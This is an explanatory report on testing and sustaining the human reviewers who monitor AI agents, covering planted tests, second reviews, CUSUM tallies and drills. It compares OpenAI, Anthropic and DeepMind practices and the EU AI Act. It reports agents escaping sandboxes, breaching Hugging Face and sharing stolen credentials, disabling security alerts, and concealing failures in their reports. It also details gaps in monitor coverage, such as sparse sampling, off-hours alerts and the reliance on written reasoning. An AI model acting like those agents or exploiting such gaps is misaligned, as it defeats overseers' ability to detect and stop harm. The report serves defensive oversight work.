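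In 2021, ACR Bulletin's *Bringing Peer Learning to Accreditation* acknowledged that nearly 20 years of scored peer review had not been shown to have a meaningful impact. The American College of Radiology now also accepts peer learning, in which radiologists learn from each other's cases without scoring them. An AI company could similarly separate measurement from learning. The testing team would measure misses with hidden verdicts, and the reviewers would discuss the missed cases without scoring each other.

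### Using an AI model as the second reviewer

An AI system could reread all 50,000 cleared cases, but people would have to investigate what it flagged. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones, a team that reads 50 transcripts a week would need about ten weeks to investigate those 500 or so cases. The company would also need to sample the cases that both the first monitor and the AI had cleared.

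Several AI models together can find more faults than the best one alone. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used five models to look for faults in tests of AI agents and compared their findings with 24 faults that experts had corrected. The best single model pinpointed 13, and the five together pinpointed 20. But an AI doesn't always find what people miss. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared people and language models at selecting relevant records for a literature review. Of the 316 records confirmed as relevant, the models found none that both human workflows had missed.

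The company should be careful about treating a second model's agreement as confirmation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

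Recent models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three models gave only about as much information as 1.4 independent judges (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56)).

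Changing the type of AI may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and general language models made errors in the same places. A weaker model might be more useful as a second reader than its accuracy suggests. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five smaller, openly available models to six leading ones doubled the independent information, from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models from different companies (91.5 against 93.3 per cent).

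None of these studies measured whether an AI misses the same problems in agent transcripts as a human monitor does. A company can measure this with a method that *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes for doctors. The doctor and the AI judge the same cases separately, and evaluators compare both with a reference answer. In the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases, only the doctor is wrong in 80, only the AI in 60, and both in 15. The AI is therefore right in 80 of the 95 cases the doctor gets wrong, or 84 per cent. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in only about 7 cases, about half as many as in the example.

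Measuring the overlap precisely takes many cases because shared errors are rare. At these error rates, a pair with unrelated errors would pass the paper's proposed test in only 3 per cent of 1,000-case audits and 60 per cent of 20,000-case audits. AI companies will rarely have that many cases with known answers, which is another reason not to build the second reviewer on the same model as the automated monitor.

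### Reviewing closed alerts and declined escalations

A random sample can miss the most serious closures, so the company should also review every case where staff confirmed forbidden behaviour and let the run continue, as with the June 27 alert at OpenAI. It should also review every case that a reviewer escalated and someone with more authority decided not to act on. Such escalations are usually few, and the reviewer's concern is already a reason to look again.

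Second reviewers can start with the notes on closed cases, which take little effort to search. In a set of 220 conversations that Zhang and colleagues examined, the AI judge had noted a suspected fault in 125, but none of these notes made the automated check fail because nobody had connected the notes to the check. Many of the faults involved orders the agent had mishandled, and the judge had filed almost all of those under "brand voice" because it had no better category. Human monitors' concerns can get lost in the same way if their form offers only "harmless" and "escalate". Searching cleared cases for notes such as "odd, but probably fine" would recover some of these concerns.

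People who know an outcome tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Anyone who rereads the June 27 alert today knows that agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later, so the warning looks obvious. A reviewer with that knowledge may blame the staff for missing something that few people would have noticed at the time.

The company should therefore assess whether the alert was a real problem separately from whether the staff made a sound decision. The second reviewer should use everything known today to assess the alert, but should judge the decision after seeing only what was available when the staff made it. Before learning the original decision or the outcome, the reviewer should write down what they would have done. The company should also mix the file with similar alerts that ended harmlessly, so that its selection doesn't reveal the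 outcome.

If several reviewers would also have closed the alert, replacing the person who closed it is unlikely to help. The alert may have lacked necessary information, or the rules may have been unclear. If most would have stopped the run, the company has more reason to retrain the person who let it continue.

### Checking summaries against the raw log

A second reviewer who reads the same AI-written summary as the first can't find what the summary left out. Suppose summaries omit the decisive step in 20 per cent of real problems, and each reviewer independently catches 90 per cent of the rest, or 72 per cent of the total. If all their misses were unrelated, the two together would catch 92 per cent, but because they share the summary's omissions, they catch only 79 per cent. Adding more readers of the same summaries could not raise this above 80 per cent.

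An agent's explanation can't replace the log either. Passi and Singh warn that these explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents' reports can conceal failures.

A result that looks right may not match the underlying data. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, one task was to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground in each frame of a video. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. The code runs without errors and the chart still looks plausible. A reviewer would have to compare some labels with the original frames to notice the shift.

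Second reviewers should have the raw log, and for at least part of the sample they should read it before the summary. When a log is too long to read in full, they can find false statements by tracing each important claim in the summary back to the log. To find omissions, they can search the log for consequential actions, such as logins, deletions and outside connections, and check whether the summary mentions each one.

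## How do you keep the checks themselves from decaying?

Planted tests and second reviews only work if someone keeps writing new cases, scores the answers honestly and makes sure managers act on the results. People can neglect these jobs as easily as monitors neglect alerts, because nothing visible happens when they do. A checking programme can therefore keep producing scores long after they have stopped being a useful measure of the monitors' work.

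### How checking programmes fail

| What goes wrong | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| The test cases go stale | A long run of perfect scores |
| Someone loosens the standard | Pass rates rise just after a change in the scoring rules |
| Nobody acts on the findings | The same finding appears in two reports in a row |
| Experienced people leave | Only one person can explain why a test case exists |
| The company installs a new agent version | The newest test results are older than the agent |

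Even a good monitor should miss a test now and then. Someone who catches 90 per cent of planted violations has only about a 1 in 200 chance of catching 50 in a row. If a monitor does catch 50 in a row, they may have become much better, but the tests may also be too easy, or someone may be leaking them. The company can find out by asking an outsider to write a few tests of a new kind.

Stale tests can also draw monitors' attention away from other problems. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched for two rare letters among similar shapes, and the researchers added trials each containing one of them. When 80 per cent of the added trials contained the same letter, detection of that letter rose from 70.5 to 78.9 per cent. Detection of the other letter rose only from 66.9 to 69.9 per cent, which could be chance. Eye tracking showed that students had begun to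 look mainly at shapes resembling the frequent letter. A company that keeps testing its monitors with planted stolen keys may likewise teach them to look mainly for stolen keys.

Training people to spot one target may not help them spot a slightly different one. Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates* describes an experiment in which 16 young adults got better at spotting knives in X-rayed luggage, but the improvement did not carry over to knives of a different size.

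Standards usually loosen in small steps that each seem reasonable. A scorer accepts a vaguer explanation, someone drops a hard case as unfair, or the pass mark falls from 14 out of 20 to 13. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measures of overseers' behaviour are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once people treat it as a target. To detect loosening standards, the testing team can mix 20 answers from the previous year in with the new ones every quarter. If scorers accept 17 of those 20 and their predecessors accepted 14, the standard has changed.

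Each finding needs an owner and a due date, or it will go unresolved, like the nine vulnerabilities still open in the TSA's process after three years. The testing team should report the age of its oldest open finding and close a finding only after a new test shows that the fix worked.

Staff turnover can make a team's score misleading. If twelve monitors each catch 90 per cent of tests and four are replaced by people who catch 60 per cent, the team's catch rate falls to 80 per cent although nobody has got worse. The company should record results by person and length of service. Losing testers may do more damage, because they know which incident inspired each test case and which explanations count as a catch. They should write this down with each case.

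A new agent version may fail in unfamiliar ways and leave different traces in the log, so a good score on the old version is weak evidence about the new one. The same applies when the company replaces the automated monitor or the software that writes summaries. The company should record the versions in use with each result, so that everyone can see when a result is out of date.

### A running tally for slow decline

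A gradual decline in the monitors' performance gives no such warning. Comparing one period's scores with the next is slow, since it takes about 100 tests in each period to detect a fall in the catch rate from 90 to 75 per cent. A running tally, called a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, uses each result as it arrives. The method comes from manufacturing, and hospitals now use it to track surgeons' results.

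Suppose that monitors normally miss 10 per cent of planted violations, and the company wants to know if this rises to 25 per cent. The tally starts at zero and changes after each test:

new tally = the larger of 0 and (old tally + score)

score for a miss = ln(0.25 / 0.10) = 0.92

score for a catch = ln(0.75 / 0.90) = −0.18

The company investigates when the tally reaches a set level, here 3. Each score reflects how strongly a result suggests a decline. A monitor who misses 25 per cent is 2.5 times as likely to produce a miss as one who misses 10 per cent, but only slightly less likely to produce a catch. Taking logarithms turns these ratios into numbers that can be added.

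| Test | Result | Tally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caught | 0 |
| 2 | Missed | 0.92 |
| 3 to 7 | All caught | 0.02 |
| 8 | Caught | 0 |
| 9 | Missed | 0.92 |
| 10 | Caught | 0.74 |
| 11 | Missed | 1.66 |
| 12 | Caught | 1.48 |
| 13 | Missed | 2.40 |
| 14 | Caught | 2.22 |
| 15 | Missed | 3.14 |

After the miss on test 2, six catches in a row brought the tally back to zero. The later misses came too close together for the tally to return to zero between them. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) treats the period since the tally was last at zero as the period of abnormal performance. Here that period covers tests 9 to 15, in which the monitor missed four out of seven. A monitor with the normal miss rate would have missed 0.7 on average.

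The tally never goes below zero because a good run could otherwise hide a later decline. *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, gives this reason for the rule. Without the rule, 20 catches in a row would take the tally to −3.6, and the monitor would then have to miss eight tests in a row, instead of four, before anyone investigated.

The simple version treats all tests as equally hard. Hospitals have a similar problem because some patients are more likely to die than others, so both papers adjust the score for each patient's risk. The same formula works for planted tests. A rise in the miss rate from 10 to 25 per cent triples the odds of a miss, from 1:9 to 1:3. If p is the usual miss rate for a particular type of test, the scores for a tripling of the odds are

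miss: ln[3 / (1 − p + 3p)]

catch: ln[1 / (1 − p + 3p)]

On an easy test that monitors usually miss 2 per cent of the time, a miss adds 1.06 to the tally and a catch subtracts only 0.04. On a hard one that they miss 40 per cent of the time, a miss adds 0.51 and a catch subtracts 0.59. These scores prevent a testing team from keeping the tally low by planting easy cases.

### False alarms or delay?

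A low threshold for investigation detects a decline sooner but causes more false alarms. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) describes the two standard measures of this trade-off: the average number of results between false alarms, and the average delay before a real change sets off the alarm. If the tests are independent, the averages for the simple tally are approximately as follows.

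| Investigate at | Tests between false alarms, if monitors still miss 10% | Tests before an alarm, if they now miss 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 108 | 17 |
| 3 | 376 | 27 |
| 4 | 1,025 | 37 |

The time it takes to detect a decline, and the time between false alarms, depend on how quickly results arrive. If each of twelve monitors gets one planted violation a week, a team-wide tally receives twelve results a week. With an alarm level of 4, the tally would take about three weeks to detect a decline across the team and would raise a false alarm about once every 85 weeks.

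A separate tally for each monitor is much slower. At a level of 3, it would take about 27 weeks to notice that one person's miss rate had risen to 25 per cent, or about nine weeks if it had risen to 50 per cent. Lowering the level to 2 would cut the 27 weeks to 17, but with twelve tallies running at once, there would be a false alarm about every nine weeks instead of every 31. The company still needs the individual tallies because one person's decline barely changes the team's average.

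A yearly assessment would usually be slower still. *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons* contrasts an annual comparison of surgeons with a tally updated after every operation. In an example from Cordier and colleagues, the tally for one thyroid surgeon signalled a rise in nerve injuries at the 57th operation and again at the 192nd. The tally resets to zero after each signal.

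A company shouldn't copy its level from another setting. *Assessment of operator performance during oocyte retrievals* used a level of 1.2 to monitor senior fertility doctors, chosen to suit their expected success rates. With the scores above, two misses in a row would reach that level.

The tally also depends on a correct estimate of the normal miss rate. With the alarm level set at 3, a tally built for a 10 per cent miss rate would raise a false alarm about every 96 tests, instead of every 376, if healthy monitors actually miss 15 per cent. Ross and colleagues offer a method that doesn't need this estimate. After each result, it splits the record at every possible point and uses a standard statistical test to check whether the miss rate was higher after the split than before. In their simulations, it did about as well as a tally given the correct rates before and after the change. A new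 programme without a reliable baseline could start with this method.

A second tally can detect results that are too good. Cordier and colleagues use one to detect improvement in surgeons, and a company can use one to detect stale tests. To look for a fall in the miss rate from 10 to 5 per cent, the company would add 0.054 for each catch and subtract 0.69 for each miss. The tally would reach 3 after 56 catches in a row, and someone should then examine the tests before crediting the monitors with improvement.

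### What to do after a failed test

One miss is normal, so most misses need only feedback and a later test. The company should do more when a tally of misses reaches its threshold, or when a monitor makes a single very serious miss, such as clearing an agent that has switched off its own log.

The testing team should first confirm that the test was fair and that the evidence was on the monitor's screen. If both are true, the team should reread the cases the monitor recently cleared, because some may contain real problems. The team can use the tally to estimate how far back to go. In the sequence above, with one test a week, the suspicious stretch lasted seven weeks. A monitor who judges 50 cases a week would have judged 350 in that time. If 2 per cent of those were real problems, a monitor with a 25 per cent miss rate would have cleared about two of them.

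Rereading all 350 cases at half an hour each would take 175 hours, so second reviewers should start with those that resemble the missed tests. Meanwhile, the monitor can do other work, and a few extra tests can help show what went wrong.

| What the extra tests show | Response |
|---|---|
| Misses come mostly late in a shift | Rest, shorter stints or rotation |
| The monitor flags less of everything, including harmless lookalikes | Short practice in which problems are frequent |
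| The monitor misses more and also raises more false alarms | Retraining on the type of problem they confuse |
| Several monitors miss the same type | Clearer rules, or more evidence on the screen |
| Misses began when the queue grew | Fewer alerts or more monitors |

Before returning, the monitor should have to demonstrate competence instead of being presumed competent. *Quantitative and individualized assessment of the learning curve in preoperative planning* applies a reversed tally of this kind to trainees who choose the size of hip implants. It presumes that a trainee is not yet competent and signals only when the results show otherwise. The researchers set the level at which it signals by simulating series of 120 procedures, which is more than most companies could ask of a monitor.

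A shorter test is less reliable. If a monitor must catch 17 out of 20 practice violations to pass, one who usually catches 90 per cent will pass 87 per cent of the time, but one who still catches only 75 per cent will pass 23 per cent of the time. The company should therefore plant extra tests during the monitor's first weeks back.

### Do the remedies work?

Short practice with frequent targets has the best support. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested this on newly trained screeners in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners examined five sets of bags, and weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. They detected weapons better in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Ordinary practice may explain part of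 the improvement in the fifth set, since it came last. The improvement also may not last for a week, since the screeners examined only one set of bags after the fourth.

The practice can be spread through a session. One of the probe-trial experiments tested a block of 50 extra trials, half of which had a target, against 50 target trials scattered through the session. Both improved the detection of rare targets, and neither was reliably better than the other. False alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent, although they had risen in Wolfe's earlier laboratory work. The task was to find a letter T among Ls, so monitors who judge ambiguous transcripts could well raise more false alarms.

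This suggests that planted tests can improve detection as well as measure it, if they come often enough and resemble the real problems. The probe-trial paper also cites research in which detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that had not, though other differences between the airports could explain this. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

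Feedback after every case can make monitors more reluctant to flag rare problems, but Caruso and colleagues note that people come to expect more targets when they get feedback only during bursts in which targets are frequent. A company should therefore tell monitors how they did on planted tests, but not congratulate them each time they correctly clear a harmless case.

Retraining can also teach people what normal looks like. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, novices who learned to recognise 14 categories of harmless objects, rather than threats, could then search simulated baggage effectively. This is promising for monitoring AI agents because nobody can list every form of misconduct in advance. But agents' normal behaviour changes with each version, so this training would go out of date too.

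Regular practice without AI is a sensible precaution, but there is little evidence on how much a company needs. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it to preserve the skills that oversight requires. If AI caused the fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate, mixing aided and unaided work didn't prevent it. Unaided sessions at least show how well monitors can find problems on their own.

The case for rotation rests mostly on reasoning. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between aided and unaided versions of the same task, but they don't report testing it. Someone who moves to an unfamiliar group of agents may miss more at first, so the company should compare their results before and after each move.

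Changing the workload can help more than asking people to try harder. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes experiments in which people missed fewer rare targets when they worked in pairs, when each person looked for a different type, or when they could correct their last answer. Monitors could divide the work, with one looking for misused credentials and another for unauthorised connections. They could also have a few minutes to reopen a case they have just closed. By contrast, the probe-trial paper cites experiments in which showing people the parts of an image they hadn't looked at did not help.

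The work also has to be bearable. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about using what they knew of the AI's weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops studied people's experiences, so they don't show which approach catches more errors.

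Nuclear operators and airline pilots must requalify regularly. In the United States, licensed reactor operators take an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination as part of a programme lasting at most two years. Those who work too few shifts in a quarter must spend time under supervision before they return to the controls. Under the standard rules for US airlines, captains need a proficiency check every twelve months, with another check or simulator training in between. Pilots must also have made three take-offs and landings in the last 90 days.

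These rules show how often regulators think skills need checking, but they don't prove the intervals are right. Their most useful lesson for AI companies is that people who have worked recently still need testing on rare emergencies, and that a simulator can supply those emergencies. The examinations are also announced, so they show what people can do when trying their best. A monitor who catches 95 per cent of violations in an examination but 70 per cent in secret tests probably still has the skill, so the company should look at workload, attention or reluctance to flag.

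### An illustrative year for twelve monitors

The numbers in this schedule are invented, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Each monitor judges 50 cases a week for 48 weeks, and two testers, who don't report to the head of monitoring, run the programme.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Every week | Each monitor gets one planted violation and one harmless lookalike, and rereads two colleagues' cases without seeing their verdicts |
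| Every month | Each monitor spends half a day on raw logs, without alerts or summaries; the testers report their oldest open finding |
| January and February | Each monitor gets a second planted violation a week, to establish a baseline |
| March | Monitors rotate between groups of agents |
| April | Outsiders try to pick the planted cases out of the queue; scorers re-mark 20 old answers |
| June | End-to-end drill |
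| September | Outside evaluators plant 60 tests of their own; monitors rotate again |
| November | Each monitor requalifies on 20 announced cases, including rare emergencies |
| December | The board reviews the results; permission to run the agents lapses unless it renews it |

The first eight weeks produce 192 results. If monitors miss 19 of them, the measured miss rate is 10 per cent, but the true rate could be about 6 to 15 per cent. The testers should treat the first few alarms cautiously and update the baseline in the spring, unless the tally suggests that a decline has already begun.

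Over the year, the testers need 672 violations and 576 lookalikes. Building them at two hours each would take about 2,500 hours, roughly a year's work for one and a half people. The tests, rereads and unaided sessions would take about a tenth of the monitors' time. A company that finds this too much work can plant fewer tests, but it will notice declines later.

Some events should force a recheck before the next scheduled one.

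| Event | Early recheck |
|---|---|
| A new agent version, automated monitor or summary tool | 60 tests built from the new logs, within two weeks |
| Three monitors or one tester leave within a quarter | Extra tests for newcomers; another person re-marks recent answers |
| An outsider or ordinary employee finds a problem that monitors cleared | Reread similar cases and add the problem to the tests |
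| The number of alerts rises by half | Reread a sample from the busiest days |
| The team catches 56 tests in a row | An outsider writes new tests |

Sixty tests are enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 90 to 60 per cent, but probably not a fall to 80 per cent. A good result after an update therefore doesn't justify skipping the weekly tests.

### A drill that tests the checkers too

In the June drill, an outside evaluator tests the people who test the monitors. With the board chair's agreement, the evaluator asks one monitor to clear every planted violation for up to six weeks, and tells that monitor which cases are planted. Another person secretly rereads the monitor's real cases the same day so that no real problem gets through.

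Four misses raise the monitor's tally from zero to 3.68, so the alarm should come by the fourth week. The evaluator records whether the testers notice the alarm, reread the monitor's earlier cases and tell someone who can take the monitor off the queue, and whether that person acts.

In the final week, an agent in an isolated environment does something it has no permission to do. The monitor notes that the behaviour is real but lets the run continue, as OpenAI's staff did on June 27. A random reread would probably miss this, since second reviewers see only 24 of about 600 cases a week. The rule that someone must review every decision to let such a run continue should catch it. The evaluator measures how long it takes a second reviewer to open the case and someone to stop the agent.

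Afterwards, the evaluator explains the drill to everyone and clears the monitor's name. If nobody has raised the alarm after six weeks, the board should ask how many real declines the testers may have missed, and should trust the year's other scores less until it knows.

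## What do AI developers and the law require now?

As far as the public record shows, no AI developer has run such a drill or measured how many problems its human reviewers miss. Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has published rules about how fast its staff should act, who may decide, and when software should act without them. European law will require competent overseers for some AI systems, but the requirement doesn't apply yet, and it sets no standard for how much they must catch.

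### How long may an agent keep going?

OpenAI first published the new rules in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. If an agent has probably broken through a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. According to the technical report, these pages go out at any hour, and the people who receive them may end the experiment.

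The automated review takes time too. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, a reviewer model reads the most advanced training runs whenever an agent finishes a turn or condenses its earlier work, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. Even if OpenAI meets all three limits, an agent could work for about 90 minutes before anyone had to pause it, with 30 minutes before the check, 30 before the alert and 30 while staff investigate. On July 11, agents uploaded a specially built file to Hugging Face and were sharing that company's live credentials with each other 29 minutes later.

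The pause rule does little about staff who are confident and wrong, as those on call on June 27 seem to have been. To address this, OpenAI is working on a list of behaviours that staff must escalate. It will include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, and the June 27 activity appears to fit both. With such a list, staff couldn't close an alert just because they had traced it to an evaluation.

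OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Restart approval matters because OpenAI resumed its evaluations on July 7 without understanding what the agents had been doing. The new procedure will cover misbehaviour that employees notice as well as automated alerts, so the team that saw the message board in late May would have had somewhere to report it. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some of these early signals could have led to an earlier response, and goes further in its companion post, saying they should have.

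### Testing people or doing without them

Most of these measures either hurry the human monitors or reduce how much depends on them.

| OpenAI's measure | Status | Effect on human monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Alert within 30 minutes | Goal | Gives them an earlier start |
| Pause unless staff show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Expected for the most severe alerts | Limits how long they can hesitate |
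| Automatic termination if nobody responds | In development | Replaces them when they are absent |
| Tools that stop all evaluations of one type | In development | Makes their decisions easier to carry out |
| Automated probing of security controls | In progress | Tests software, and people only if the alerts reach them unannounced |
| Decision rights | In progress | Settles who decides, not how well |

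Automated probing comes closest to a planted test. OpenAI is adding software that regularly checks whether its controls work, along with decoys that no legitimate task would touch. If a probe imitated an agent scanning the network, and the alert went to on-call staff who didn't know a probe had caused it, OpenAI would learn whether they paused the run. OpenAI hasn't said that it uses the probes this way.

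The 30-minute rule makes staff easier to check, because each time they are paged, OpenAI can record whether they paused the activity or found evidence that the alert was false. But this measures only whether they followed the rule, so a team that wrongly dismissed every real problem within 20 minutes would have a perfect compliance record.

Automatic termination would have made no difference on June 27, because staff did respond, and answering the page would presumably stop the countdown even if the person then made the wrong decision. OpenAI's eventual goal, fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, would prevent that mistake, but someone would still have to decide when to restart. If only five of 100 automatic shutdowns involved real problems, a manager who approved every restart without looking would be right 95 times. Managers would soon have the same reasons to stop looking as reviewers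 of harmless alerts, so the company would need to test the people who approve restarts.

### Alerts that wait until Monday

How quickly a person can respond depends on whether the system contacts anyone. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), a comparison of three developers, reports that OpenAI's alerts reach people only during working hours, except in the most advanced training, and that OpenAI has switched them off for its internal Codex traffic. People may still read flagged coding sessions later, but they would get no prompt to step in while the agent was working. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* is less specific and gives the impression that the system alerts people whenever it finds a problem that may need intervention.

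A standard working week covers 40 of 168 hours, or 24 per cent. Even an urgent alert at six on a Friday evening would wait 63 hours for someone who starts at nine on Monday. OpenAI's alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came at weekends. Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on a Saturday, and another agent escaped its training environment on a Sunday in September. The timing may be coincidence, but it shows that tests of human monitors should include nights and weekends, because tests planted only on weekday mornings would measure staff at their best and miss the hours when nobody is there.

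Alerts can also fail to arrive for reasons unrelated to staffing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives the example of an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. To the person waiting for those alerts, it would have looked like a day with no incidents. A harmless test alert every few hours would reveal this kind of fault, because someone would notice when it didn't arrive.

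### Response times but no catch rate

Response times are public for two incidents at OpenAI, the alert of July 19 and the September escape. In September, the run continued for two and a half hours after a person opened the alert. If OpenAI classed that alert as one of its most severe, its rule called for a pause within 30 minutes unless staff could show that nothing was wrong.

The person who opened the alert may not be to blame, because TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed. If it did, that is a good reason to run exercises in which staff use the stop command, since a planted transcript would have tested only whether they recognised the escape. The three-minute figure, though impressive, would then cover the easiest part of the response.

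No catch rate for human reviewers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta appears to be public. OpenAI has tested its monitoring software much more thoroughly. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people or models deliberately try to defeat the system. When OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity, its current monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Nobody has published an independent check of this replay.

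The replay ends with an alert. OpenAI could extend it by giving the replayed evidence to responders and recording what they do. Everyone at the company now knows what happened, so the testers would have to change the target, the tools and the names, and include some harmless cases that look similar.

OpenAI already gives a second review to some of the traffic that its monitoring software clears. The system starts with probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sends a random 5 per cent of the traffic that the probes don't flag to the next stage, a reviewer model. The most advanced training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to that model. The company could also recheck alerts that people dismiss, but it should review a much larger share of them. Suppose staff dismiss 400 alerts in a quarter and ten of them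 were real problems. A 5 per cent sample would contain 20 alerts and have only about a 40 per cent chance of including any of the ten. That rate works for software that judges enormous amounts of traffic, but it makes more sense to reread all of the few hundred serious alerts that people close.

*How we measure alignment* has the same imbalance. OpenAI gathers evidence about its models from fixed tests, observation of real work and AI auditors that try to provoke misbehaviour. It acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour, but describes no way of measuring the people who handle the alerts. Each method has an obvious equivalent for people: planted tests, second reviews and drills. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, and testing a few dozen responders would be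 a tiny programme by comparison.

In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* also introduced a voluntary process for disclosing individual cases of concerning model behaviour, starting with six reports. Similar reports on alerts that staff wrongly dismissed would help other companies write tests, provided the reports described the evidence and the decision without naming the person.

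### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic relies more on reading transcripts afterwards. Diario TI bases its account on the company's August 2026 risk report, which has data up to July 15. Automated monitors read transcripts of internal use, and they are built on weaker models than the ones they watch. For part of the traffic, Anthropic reads only a random 0.2 per cent of transcripts. That part of the traffic included the incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

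With a sample that small, careful reviewers would have made little difference. If an incident is spread over ten transcripts, the chance that the sample includes any of them is about 2 per cent. An incident that the sample leaves out shouldn't count as a miss by the human monitors, since nobody showed it to them. But a company that measures only how reviewers handle the cases they receive would never notice what the sampling leaves out, so it needs to plant some test cases before the transcripts are sampled.

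Anthropic's human review is also slow, according to Diario TI. The company itself says that people almost always read flagged transcripts within a week. That may be soon enough to find a pattern of bad behaviour and correct it in the next model, but it is far too late to stop an agent that needs half an hour to steal credentials. METR examined the August risk report in October and concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the safeguards were strong. If METR is right, the lack of a disaster so far doesn't show that Anthropic's reviewers are good enough for more capable models.

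Outside evaluators have found faults in the monitoring at both OpenAI and Anthropic. METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of OpenAI's system between July 21 and August 11. They found that about 10 per cent of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor might have gone unreviewed between May and July. A METR researcher spent three weeks in March testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and found that a software error had left the work of some subordinate agents unchecked. Anthropic corrected the error in less than 24 hours, and OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults in its own system. These findings all concern software and coverage, but the quick repairs suggest that outside tests of the human reviewers would also produce results the companies could act on.

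Google DeepMind has also published an account of how it monitors its internal agents. Like the other two companies, it uses several layers of monitoring and relies on reading the models' written reasoning, which all three regard as a fragile source of evidence. A human reviewer who has learned to look for an agent's admission that it is breaking the rules may do badly if later models stop writing such admissions, so some planted tests should contain no incriminating reasoning. Diario TI's comparison doesn't include Meta.

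### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers are the companies that develop such a system or sell it under their own name. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

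Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor how the system operates, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties match the conditions for good oversight quite well, but the articles describe what overseers must be able to do, not how often they succeed. An organisation could hold training certificates for all its overseers, give them a stop button, warn them about automation bias and still not know that they miss half the problems. Article 15 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but no article sets a minimum catch rate for the overseer or requires anyone to measure it.

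For now, an organisation that prefers training records to planted tests has a good case that it is obeying the law, but regulators could reasonably read Article 14 more strictly. The word "effectively" in that article arguably already implies measurement. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks and to test their systems against metrics chosen in advance, and a provider that counts on human oversight to make a system safe would struggle to show that the oversight works without ever testing the people who do it.

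The Act comes closest to requiring a second review in its rule for systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance, such as face recognition in a crowd. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each would wrongly confirm 10 per cent of false matches, and their mistakes were unrelated, the pair would wrongly confirm 1 per cent. This reduces false alarms, but because both people must agree, the pair will also reject more true matches than one person would. A company looking for missed problems should instead investigate when either reviewer flags a case.

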